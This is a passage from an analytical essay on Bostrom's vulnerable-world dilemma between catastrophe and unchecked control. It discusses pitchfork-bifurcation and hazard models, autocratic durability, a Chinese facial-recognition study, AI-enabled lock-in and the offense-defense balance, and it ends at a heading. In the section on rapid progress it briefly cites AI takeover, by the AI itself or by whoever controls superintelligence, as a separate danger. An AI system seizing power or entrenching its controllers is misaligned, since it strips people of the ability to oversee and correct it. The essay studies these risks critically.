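3. The warning may be too short to build that capacity afterwards, so it has to exist beforehand.
4. An authority that can intercept nearly every attack can also intercept nearly every protest, plot or revolt against itself.
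5. Sooner or later somebody will use the capacity that way, and nobody will then be able to take it back.

On this view, a society that refuses the capacity suffers the catastrophe, and one that accepts it comes under unchecked control. Bostrom treats the claim about technology as an open question and defends versions of the claims about interception and warning. He recognizes that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, but he does not argue that it must lead to unchecked control.

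### The buckling world

In *The Buckling World Hypothesis*, Rosco Hunter uses a plastic ruler to illustrate how a society might slide toward one extreme or the other. A ruler pushed gently at both ends springs back to straight after a nudge. If the push is hard enough, the straight position stops being stable, and the slightest nudge makes the ruler bow upward or downward and stay bowed.

In Hunter's analogy, technological progress is the force on the ruler, and the ruler's curvature is state power, meaning the state's capacity to prevent and reduce threats to its own security. With modest technology, a moderate level of power is stable because a government that drifts toward tyranny cannot watch people closely enough to anticipate a revolt, and citizens lack the means to bring down a reasonably functional state. Past some threshold, individuals can challenge the state so easily and so often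 that it must either increase its control or lose it. Surveillance then lets a tyrannical state predict and prevent resistance, while a collapsed state is hard to rebuild because dangerous technology remains available.

Hunter's example of the state's reaction is the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which led to mass surveillance, airport security and the war on terror. The example supports the claim that attacks make governments seek more power, but it doesn't show a government becoming a tyranny, since the country still had elections and courts that could rule against the government.

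Hunter's article makes its case in words and a diagram. The standard equation for the pattern, which mathematicians call a pitchfork bifurcation, is

dx/dt = μx − x³

Here x is state power relative to today's balance, so positive values mean a stronger state and negative values a weaker one. The symbol μ (mu) measures how far technology has gone beyond the threshold, and is negative before technology reaches it. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which state power changes.

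If μ = −0.25, before the threshold, and a shock raises state power x to 0.1, then x changes at a rate of −0.025 − 0.001 = −0.026. The rate is negative, so state power falls back toward zero.

When μ = 0.25, the same shock gives a speed of 0.025 − 0.001 = 0.024, so state power keeps rising. It stops rising at x = 0.5, the square root of 0.25, where μx equals x³. If state power overshoots to 0.6, the speed is 0.15 − 0.216 = −0.066, and it falls back toward 0.5. A shock in the other direction sends it to −0.5 in the same way. Zero is still a resting point, but an unstable one, because even a small shock moves state power away from it.

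### How much the equation decides

The two stable states at 0.5 and −0.5 follow from the choice of equation and are not a discovery about technology and government. Choosing μx − x³ means assuming that the middle state becomes unstable once μ is positive and that exactly two stable states remain.

Small changes to the equation change its long-run outcomes. Suppose there is a slight, steady pressure toward a stronger state, for example because surveillance is convenient for the police. Adding a constant of 0.05 to the right-hand side to represent this, with μ still at 0.25, leaves only one resting point, at about 0.58, so anarchy is no longer a lasting outcome.

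Another equation keeps the middle stable alongside the two extremes:

dx/dt = −x(x² − a²)(x² − b²), with a smaller than b

State power can now settle at zero, at b or at −b. The values a and −a are tipping points. If a shock moves state power from zero by less than a, it returns to zero, but a larger shock sends it to b or −b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the extremes are the same as in the buckling equation, but small shocks have different results.

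| A shock moves state power to | Where it settles, buckling equation (μ = 0.25) | Where it settles, second equation (a = 0.2, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Nobody has measured x, μ, a or b for a real society, so neither equation has empirical support, and the numbers here only show how the equations behave. But the second equation shows that a world can have a stable tyranny, a stable anarchy and a stable middle at the same time, so the existence of the two extremes does not rule out a third outcome.

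The comparison also raises a better question about real societies, which is how large a shock a balanced society can absorb. If *a* is large, only a disaster would dislodge such a society. If technology gradually reduces *a*, smaller and smaller shocks will be enough, and the middle is no longer stable when *a* reaches zero. Hunter's threshold would then be the end of a long decline, during which people could still try to make the middle more robust. Even a large *a* does not guarantee permanence, since a rare shock may exceed it.

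The buckling equation also fits parts of Hunter's account poorly. Just past the threshold, the new stable states are close to the old one. At μ = 0.01 they are at 0.1 and −0.1, which is too close to the middle to call them "tyranny" and "anarchy". And if μ falls below zero again, perhaps because somebody invents a good defense, both extremes disappear and state power returns to the middle. Hunter describes tyranny and anarchy as very hard to leave, so a faithful equation would need some form of lock-in that this one lacks.

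Hunter acknowledges some of these problems, calling the article's picture of state power perhaps too deterministic and saying that a civilization, unlike a ruler, can resist being pushed somewhere it doesn't want to go. Hunter also adopts Bostrom's broad meaning of "technology", which includes institutional designs. Given that definition, it seems odd to treat technological progress as a single force that always weakens the middle ground between catastrophe and unchecked control. A better way of auditing the police would also be technological progress, and it would presumably strengthen that middle ground.

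### Schmachtenberger's attractors

Daniel Schmachtenberger's two "attractors", breakdown and oppressive control, are a similar pair. In *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part interview, he says that technology is increasing both destructive and creative power exponentially. People build the systems of control in response to the danger.

Much of Schmachtenberger's explanation concerns competition between ordinary, self-interested people. In a conversation with the podcast host Nate Hagens (2022), he describes two tribes that live near a forest. If one tribe spares the trees, the other will cut them down and use the wealth to win the next war. So both cut trees as fast as they can, although both would be better off with a forest. He calls this a multipolar trap. A national government can end such a trap by creating a national park and arresting anyone who logs there, but no authority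 can do the same for the oceans or the atmosphere.

This is close to Bostrom's Type 2b, and it likewise gives little reason for total surveillance, since officials can count the stumps and impose fines. The trap does create a need for some authority over states, and Schmachtenberger recognizes the danger in that. In the conversation with Hagens, he asks how something so powerful could avoid corruption and what would keep it in check. He answers that the world needs effective global governance that "does not have to be a government" and could be decentralized.

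Hagens doubted that the problem is only global. He said governments also fail to restrain growth at home, citing Germany importing coal during an energy emergency and Brazil clearing rainforest to grow soybeans. Schmachtenberger replied that a country that gives up growth loses ground to its rivals, so these decisions are part of the global competition too. He agreed that people have sometimes beaten powerful interests, as they did over cigarettes and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But each of those cases involved a small part of the economy, whereas every industry needs energy.

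Schmachtenberger's third attractor has to avoid both breakdown and oppressive control. One part of the interview is titled "Benevolent dictatorship doesn't work", which rules out a benevolent version of the second outcome. Benjamin Life's summary, *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, describes the third attractor more fully as an "antifragile, participatory civilization", one that grows stronger under stress and spreads capacity and wisdom widely instead of concentrating them.

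These properties are desirable, but for now the third attractor is a list of requirements for a solution, without a mechanism that would restore the balance after a disturbance. Life's summary doesn't explain who would stop a small group that began to build a weapon, or what would restrain the people who stopped it. Decentralized governance would also need someone with the power to make a country monitor its laboratories if it refused, and the summary doesn't identify anyone.

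Later use hasn't made the term "third attractor" more precise, and it fits so many different hopes that it excludes very little. *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025), an event announcement by Daniela Bomatter, presents it as one of many similar visions, including "Game B", "Metamodern Society" and "The Noosphere".

Life also writes that the obvious cure for each failure leads to the other, with attempts to escape chaos producing repressive control and vice versa. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that both outcomes last. If people can escape the control, it has not become locked in. A society that kept alternating between disorder and repression would be miserable, but it would not have settled permanently into either.

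The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that there is no historical precedent for a strategy that can prevent both catastrophic risks and "control dystopias". It reviews campaigns against pollution, climate change, drugs and nuclear weapons, and concludes that most efforts to improve the world either failed or caused serious harm elsewhere. The institute says it is still developing methods for finding better solutions.

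The record the institute describes is a reason for modesty about grand plans, but the lack of a precedent proves less than it seems to, because there is also no precedent for a permanent worldwide tyranny or for a weapon that anyone could use to end civilization. The institute also makes the record look worse by comparing today's nuclear arsenals with those at the beginning of the Cold War, when few bombs existed. The number of warheads has fallen greatly since 1986, when the superpowers had about 70,000.

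A version of the same dilemma has become common in discussions of artificial intelligence. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path* contrasts "Let It Rip", in which everyone gets access to powerful AI, with "Lock It Down", in which governments or extremely wealthy companies control it. It attributes the chaos of the decentralized option to power without responsibility. On this account, the chaos may be avoidable, because spreading power widely is dangerous when the people who receive it answer to nobody. The same could be true of concentrating power.

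### From strong capacity to unchecked control

The world may need a much stronger capacity to stop attacks, but that capacity leads to unchecked control only if nobody can place lasting limits on it. All these versions of the forced choice assume that nobody can, though this premise is seldom stated.

The vertical axis of Hunter's diagram measures a state's capacity to deal with threats, but the top of the scale is labelled "absolute tyranny", which builds in the premise that a highly capable state is a tyranny. A state that stopped nearly every bioweapon, and whose leaders left office when they lost an election, would be placed near the top and so classed as a tyranny. A second axis, for how easily citizens can restrain or remove their rulers, would distinguish the two. Adding it would not show whether a real state could stay both that capable and that accountable, which depends on politics.

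Bostrom restricts his argument in a way that conflicts with the premise. The argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a "very large supermajority" strongly condemns and that the country's most powerful groups also condemn. This would include building a weapon to destroy a city but not founding a political party.

This limits the capacity's intended purpose but may not prevent other uses. If everyone wears a camera, the cameras that can record someone growing a pathogen can also record someone attending an opposition meeting. By contrast, a company that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences learns almost nothing about its customers' politics. Bostrom also mentions a reduced version of the Panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the cameras. Most people would be unmonitored, but whoever controlled the list could add a political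 rival to it.

There are serious reasons to believe the premise for the most dangerous weapons. If one person can kill billions, anyone with a right to avoid surveillance is a gap in the system. Bostrom agrees, and compares a country that refused the necessary surveillance because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country were well governed in every other way. The judges, journalists and opposition leaders who would normally hold the watchers to account would have to be under surveillance too. Police with only hours to act may also have no time to ask a court for permission.

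But a right to escape observation is only one kind of limit. A judge can review an arrest and order the prisoner's release. Voters can replace the head of the surveillance agency without switching off its cameras. Independent auditors can check what officials did with the recordings. Each of these would restrain the people who act on the information without making it easier to build a weapon unseen. They could all fail, especially if the agency used its recordings to blackmail the judge or the auditor. This danger doesn't prove that limits are impossible, and good design might reduce it.

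The premise also has to be very strong to force a choice between catastrophe and unchecked control. If limits on a powerful agency had a 0.1 percent chance of failing irreversibly each year, they would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. The remaining 10 percent risk is worrying, but people could compare it with the risk of catastrophe and try to reduce it. Accepting the capacity would amount to accepting unchecked control only if the limits were certain to fail quickly.

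The plausibility of the premise therefore depends on the weapon. If only 10,000 specialists can use it, stopping nine in ten attempts removes most of the danger, and police who need warrants and answer to courts might manage that. If anyone can make it from household materials in an afternoon, the police would have to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time, and it is much less clear who could stop them from misusing what they saw.

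## Whether unchecked control would be safe or lasting

In the forced choice, unchecked control is treated as the safe option because civilization survives, even though people lose their freedom. That makes sense only if whoever has control is unlikely to devastate civilization. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in his Effective Altruism Forum essay that a global surveillance state would probably add more risk than it removed. Commenters criticized the essay for overstating Bostrom's position, but most of Tabarrok's argument does not depend on how he summarized it.

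### A state that must first keep power

A global surveillance state can stop people from building black balls only while it remains in power, so its rulers have a reason to secure their position, whatever other aims the state has. Writers on artificial intelligence call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being shut down.

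Tabarrok expects the rulers to crush dissent first. He supposes that at least 15 percent of the population would strongly resent and resist such a government. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also 15 percent of humanity, so a state that executed everyone who resisted could cause the devastation it was meant to prevent. The rulers would also find it useful to blame an unpopular group for whatever went wrong.

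Rulers with unchecked control would have reasons to prevent harmless inventions too. Europe's feudal dynasties were stable for centuries while their powerful subordinates were landholders bound to them by family, religion and custom. Merchants and industrialists then grew rich and demanded political influence. A state that must avoid being overthrown would not want such newcomers, and Tabarrok thinks it would use its authority over dangerous technology to stop the whole economy from changing. Humanity would then stay poor until some natural disaster killed it off.

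The same rulers would want weapons that nobody else had. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to break away, and his High-tech Panopticon relies on AI to interpret the recordings. Tabarrok expects the state to go further and search for black balls, while stopping anyone else from developing defenses against them.

This assumes that the rulers are loyal to their task. A religious, ethnic or commercial faction that captured the state could preside over billions of deaths and still be better off by its own standards.

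Tabarrok also disputes a step in Bostrom's case for global governance. Bostrom writes that once an effective world authority exists, the solution to destructive competition between states "becomes trivial", because the authority can simply forbid it. Tabarrok answers that a government able to solve a problem may still lack the motive. Governments already have the power to tax carbon or charge for driving in crowded cities, but few do, and many subsidize fossil fuels and farming that drains aquifers. Competition between countries might explain why a government does too little about pollution that drifts abroad, but not why it would pay people to pollute. He blames organized interest groups, self-protective bureaucracies and voters with little reason to stay informed, all of which a world state would have on a larger scale.

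He also points out that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. No government has killed 15 percent of humanity, but governments and conquerors have come much closer than terrorists have.

### Replies available to Bostrom

Bostrom had already conceded much of this. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. He also expects a world authority to be prone to bureaucratic sclerosis and to drifting from the public interest. But he thinks that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for general protection against weapons that anyone could use. To refute him, Tabarrok has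 to show that the dangers outweigh this protection, and he has less evidence for that than for the dangers themselves.

The 15 percent figure is a guess, and resenting a government is far from being killed by it. Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, begins with the more than 100 million civilians who died under governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China in the twentieth century. But Caplan, an economist, argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Rulers who wanted only to keep their positions and stop weapons could presumably kill far fewer people than Stalin or Mao did. Good surveillance might reduce the killing further, because police who know who the plotters are have less reason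 to terrorize a whole province. This is reassuring only if the rulers want nothing more, and twentieth-century totalitarians wanted much more, which better surveillance would have helped them get.

The argument about weapons is weaker. Countries have built weapons of mass destruction largely because other countries had them or might get them, and a world state would have no foreign rivals. Its remaining enemies would be rebels and ambitious insiders. A contagious pathogen would not be much use against insiders, who work close to the rulers, but it might be some use against a breakaway region. Tabarrok is right that some of the deadliest wars, including the American Civil War, took place inside a single country.

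His point about motives is harder to answer, but Bostrom could reply that a pathogen that killed billions could also kill the rulers and their families, so they would have a stronger incentive to prevent it than most politicians have to reduce carbon emissions. This reply works for weapons whose effects spread everywhere, but much less well if the rulers can shelter from the damage while other people suffer it.

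### Adding the two hazards together

A simple model can explicitly compare the danger from the controller with the danger from the attackers, which the discussion so far has not done. All the numbers in the model are invented.

Let c be the amount of control, from 0 for none to 1 for total. The total hazard, in percent per year, is the hazard from attacks plus the hazard from the controller. Suppose the two are:

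attacks: 2e^(−5c)

controller: c²

With no control, the hazard is 2 percent a year, all of it from attackers. The first steps toward control stop many attacks and add little danger from the controller. Later steps stop few attacks, because few are left, and each adds more danger than the last. The total hazard is lowest where one more step would add as much danger as it removes, which happens when 10e^(−5c) = 2c, at a control level of c ≈ 0.47. The hazard there is about 0.4 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent under total control.

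Now keep the same controller and change only the effect of control on attacks:

attacks: 2(1 − c¹⁰)

Since c¹⁰ is tiny until c is close to 1, control gives almost no protection until it is nearly complete.

| Control (c) | Total hazard if protection comes early | Total hazard if protection comes late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.06 |
| 0.47 | 0.41 | 2.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 2.45 |
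| 0.9 | 0.83 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

If protection comes early, an intermediate level of control is safest. The chance of getting through a century without devastation is about 66 percent at a control level of c = 0.47, compared with 36 percent under total control and 14 percent with no control. If protection comes late, intermediate control is worse than either extreme, because people live with a dangerous controller and attackers still get through. Control then has to exceed about 0.92 to do any good, and total control is safest.

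Much of the disagreement about the forced choice is therefore about the shape of one curve, and each shape corresponds to a different kind of attack. Suppose a plotter has to buy equipment, recruit helpers and test the product, and the police could notice any of these steps. If total control would detect such a plot five times on average, and the chances of detection are independent, the plot escapes detection at control level c with probability e^(−5c). The second formula, c¹⁰, describes attackers who can choose among ten separate routes, such as ten countries or ten suppliers, and who will find any route that is open. If each route is closed with probability c, independently of the others, all ten are closed with probability c¹⁰.

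A pathogen that takes five people a year to make is closer to the first kind of attack, while a bomb made from glass and a battery is closer to the second, as is any weapon whose makers can move to a country that won't police them. An attack may also combine the two, with several routes that each have several steps. Bostrom wants a capacity that works against *any* black ball, so he has to plan for the second kind, but someone who worries mainly about pathogens that need a skilled team can reasonably plan for the first.

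The controller's hazard curve matters as much, and nobody has measured that either. When protection comes late, total control beats no control only because the invented figures put the controller's hazard at 1 percent a year and the attackers' at 2. If the controller's were 3 percent, the safest policy would be no control at all, even against a weapon that only total coverage could stop. A society with good checks on its police can safely give them more control. For example, if courts and auditors cut the controller's hazard to a tenth at every level of control, and protection comes early, the safest level of control rises to about c = 0.82 and the total hazard falls to about 0.1 percent.

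The model treats checking DNA orders and putting cameras in bedrooms as different amounts of the same thing. It measures only devastation, so a miserable tyranny that killed nobody would rate as perfectly safe. It also holds the hazards constant over time, which leaves out the risk that a worse government inherits the system.

### What has ended autocracies

Unchecked control might not last, whether or not it is safe. A worldwide tyranny that collapsed after 70 years would not be a final outcome, and the hazard from attackers would return when it fell.

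The best-known totalitarian regimes were short-lived. In chapter extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. He asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or were brief by accident. Totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk if it always ends quickly, but if the world was merely lucky, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

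Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian rule is succession. A founder's heirs may not share the founder's convictions, especially if they have seen how people live elsewhere. A totalitarian state could try to shield its future leaders from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are technology that helps to solve succession and political movement toward world government. A world government would have no free neighbors to demoralize its heirs and no rivals to fall behind.

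Preventing a ruler from aging would do little to keep them in power unless they could also detect disloyalty. Relatively few dictators die of old age in office. Most lose power to the people around them, who get tired of waiting, and ambitious deputies would have even more reason to act against a ruler who never grew old. Longer life might do more to preserve a regime's ideology, which in the Soviet Union and China softened after a founder-like figure died in office.

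Every ruler who needs other people to carry out orders risks their defection. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A ruler with machines that could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks would not need their cooperation, but would depend on whoever builds, repairs and instructs the machines. That group would be much smaller and easier to watch, but it could also seize power more easily. The machines would also have to follow the ruler's instructions, which engineers cannot yet guarantee.

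Popular revolt usually succeeds with the help of defectors, since unarmed crowds rarely defeat soldiers who are willing to shoot. Surveillance works against revolt by finding the organizers before a crowd forms. Foreign rivals conquered Nazi Germany and put the Soviet Union under constant economic and military strain. Only a world government or an overwhelming military lead would remove that pressure.

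To last, a regime would have to deal with all of these threats, because any one of them is enough to end it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, calls this "a tall order", since the regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

A regime with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year lasts a century on average and has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of collapse has to be below 0.07 percent. If power changes hands every 20 years, the regime has to survive 50 successions in that time. For even odds of surviving them all, each needs an almost 99 percent chance of success, even if nothing else ever goes wrong.

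In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admits this involves guesswork. The figure combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it endures, so it doesn't show how durable he thinks one would be. He adds that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government, in which case uniting against threats to humanity might be the greater threat.

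### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Most claims about technology and the durability of autocracy are speculation, but in *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and combined these with records of nearly three million government purchases. One police contract, in Heilongjiang Province, specified a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

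They found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the following quarter. Purchases showed little sign of rising beforehand, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because the police buy it in troubled places, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The economists used local weather to avoid this problem. When there is unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain, which the police do not control, affect whether people elsewhere protest too. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favors protest should lead to fewer protests in places where the police already have the technology.

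An extra standard deviation of past police purchases of AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The result for other public bodies counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply have both more technology and less unrest. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. It narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level when the analysis adjusts only for local GDP, but reaches it when the analysis also adjusts for population and government revenue.

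Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. This is a small step toward a police force that depends on fewer people and so has fewer potential defectors.

Beraja and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, including products for ordinary commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending on repression therefore helped fund better technology. That technology could make later repression more effective and reach other governments.

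However, one part of this loop limits itself. If the police buy more during unrest, and the purchases reduce unrest, the police will eventually have less reason to buy. Whether the whole process continues depends on the innovation, and the economists acknowledge that autocrats can discourage innovators by seizing their companies.

The study is good evidence that surveillance can make local unrest rarer. But a reduction of a quarter or a half is far from the near-perfect prevention that a permanent regime would need, and the authors say that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI. They also measured street-level unrest over a few years, which is weak evidence about the risk of a palace coup or a succession struggle. Rulers may even lose information when protests stop. Some scholars think that reports of local unrest help Beijing find out what its local officials are hiding,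 so a government that suppresses every complaint could be slow to notice its own failures.

### Goals that outlive their authors

The strongest claims about permanence concern AI systems much more capable than facial recognition. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do) would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years.

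They argue that an institution using AI could avoid the causes of collapse. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors read the founding documents differently. Digital information doesn't have to drift, because computers can keep many copies and correct errors by comparing them. AI systems could apply the founders' goals to new cases, and if people disagreed about what the founders meant, the institution could restart an earlier copy of the system and ask it. AI systems could also staff the army and the police. If the institution were already dominant when it began, no outsider would be strong enough to interfere.

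This would solve Caplan's problem of succession, since nobody would need a successor. But exact copying can preserve a goal only once someone has built a system that reliably pursues it, and it would preserve the system's flaws too. The founders would also have to write instructions for circumstances they could not imagine. Letting the system reinterpret those instructions would bring back some drift, but without reinterpretation the institution may respond badly to a new kind of threat. The three authors claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

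Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, has acknowledged that he had little support for it when he first wrote about it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. The later paper is much more careful, but it is still an argument about what machines could do in principle, with no historical cases to check it against.

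Rapid progress could also weaken the checks on power before anyone built such an institution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while courts, legislatures and human deliberation stayed roughly as slow as they are now. At that pace, a government elected for four years would hold office through what would normally be 40 years of technological change. Voters might have no chance to react to a new means of control before it was used against them.

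MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. They recommend acting early to spread data centers and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, and to keep the most advanced AI available to many parties. They think some remedies, such as agreements to share power, will work only if people adopt them beforehand. That seems right, because a group has more reason to agree to share power while it is still unsure of winning.

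### When one technology brings control by itself

In Bostrom's argument, people accept a powerful authority because they fear a weapon. A technology could also give someone that authority directly, whether or not anybody was afraid. The first state to build superintelligence, for example, might gain such an advantage that no other state could resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this a "strategic monopoly."

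In the model with two hazards, a society can move toward total control step by step and stop when the next step looks too dangerous. A strategic monopoly would instead take the world from a fairly low level of control to a very high one in a single jump, so a safe level in between would help only if somebody prevented the jump. The monopolist would have defeated its foreign rivals at the outset, and if its machines could also replace soldiers and officials, it would have little to fear from defectors. Protection from terrorists would be a side effect, if the monopolist provided it at all.

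The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not take over the world, and Bostrom thinks the Soviet program would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies. The precedent is not very close, because a bomb can only threaten people, while a superintelligent system might also watch them, govern them and design a better bomb.

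A monopoly on AI would depend on whether the leader could turn its head start into military dominance before others caught up. A six-month lead would be small at the usual pace of invention, but if research were going ten times faster, it would equal five years of ordinary progress, though factories and armies might not speed up to match. The leader would also have to hide what it was doing or move very fast, because rivals who saw a monopoly coming would have strong reason to sabotage it.

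Even if one country won a monopoly, its president could still face checks at home. If the program answered to a legislature, and several companies and agencies each controlled part of the system, someone could refuse the president's orders. Those checks would be much easier to keep than to create after a president had gained sole command of the machines. Other countries would have no say in either case.

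## How the balance of offense and defense changes the outcome

Police try to stop an attack before it happens, whereas a good enough defense would make the attack fail even if nobody knew in advance who the attacker was. The case for an all-seeing authority would then be much weaker. Whether anyone can afford such a defense depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of doing harm with the cost of preventing or absorbing it.

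A common measure of the offense-defense balance is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. For conflict between states, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* uses the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and favors defense. If a terrorist could make a pathogen for $10,000 and containing it took $1 million of vaccines and filters, the balance would be 1 to 100 and strongly favor offense.

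The balance of offense and defense depends on the weapon and the target, and it changes over time. A sea makes an island harder to invade but doesn't protect it from a missile or a virus. Stone fortresses frustrated attackers in thirteenth-century Europe, but guns could break them by the end of the fifteenth century, and defenders regained much of their advantage only after about 1660. Saying that offense "has the advantage" therefore means little without specifying the attack, the target and the period.

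### States that fear attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the balance of offense and defense central to the study of war in 1978. He wanted to explain why states that only want to be safe can still frighten one another into fighting. When one state arms itself, its neighbors become less safe and arm too, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mild when defense is easier than attack, because a state can protect itself without threatening others much. When attack is easier, a state may be safest if it strikes first.

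The balance of offense and defense can determine whether spending in an arms race levels off or keeps growing. Suppose one state spends an extra $100 million on weapons, and each side needs only 50 cents to offset every dollar the other adds. The two sides' successive responses cost $50 million, $25 million, $12.5 million and so on, and the whole race adds up to $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses grow to $150 million, $225 million and beyond, and the race ends only when one side runs out of money or attacks.

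Mistaken beliefs about the balance of offense and defense can be as dangerous as the balance itself. Before 1914, European governments expected the side that attacked first to win quickly, so they hurried to attack. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

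*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that making attack easier does not always leave states worse off, contrary to the usual view. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they arm heavily and any war is large. If offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. That last result does not carry over to weapons that could devastate civilization, because even a short war fought with them can kill billions.

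The states in Jervis's model want to survive, so a secure ability to retaliate can deter them even where no defense works. The threat of retaliation does not deter the apocalyptic residual, so protection against them depends only on how much it costs to make their attack fail.

### When both sides spend more

The balance of offense and defense often changes with how much the two sides spend, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* A single ratio misses this. If an attacker can defeat $1 million of defense with $3 million, it may not be able to defeat $2 million with $6 million. For example, if a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go around it. With twice the money, the country can close the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line had such a gap along the Belgian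 border, apparently in large part because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium.

Their model of software attacks is simple enough to work by hand. A computer system has N hidden flaws. The attackers find A of them and the defenders find D, both at random, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. The average number of flaws that the attackers can still use is

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

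| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attackers, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defenders, because they have missed so few. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defenders eventually have enough troops to hold the whole front.

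The last column of the table, based on the same assumptions, is less encouraging. If attackers need only one usable flaw to cause a catastrophe, they are as likely to have one they can use when both sides have found nine flaws as when both have found one. Almost all the safety comes from fixing the last flaw. The police face the same difficulty with a weapon that needs to succeed only once.

In the model, no new flaws appear and the two sides' discoveries are independent. In practice, programmers keep adding flaws, so the defenders have to find them faster than they are added. If similar tools led both sides to the same flaws, that would help the defenders, because attackers would mostly find flaws that were already fixed. But the defenders also have to repair what they find. If both sides find all ten flaws and the defenders repair only eight, the attackers can still use the other two.

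Missile defense probably never reaches the point where more spending by both sides helps the defender. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. Ten interceptors against ten missiles let one through on average, and 100 against 100 let ten through. To keep the average at one when 1,000 missiles arrive, the defender needs three interceptors for each missile, or 3,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever block every path to the target, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

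### An antidote for every danger

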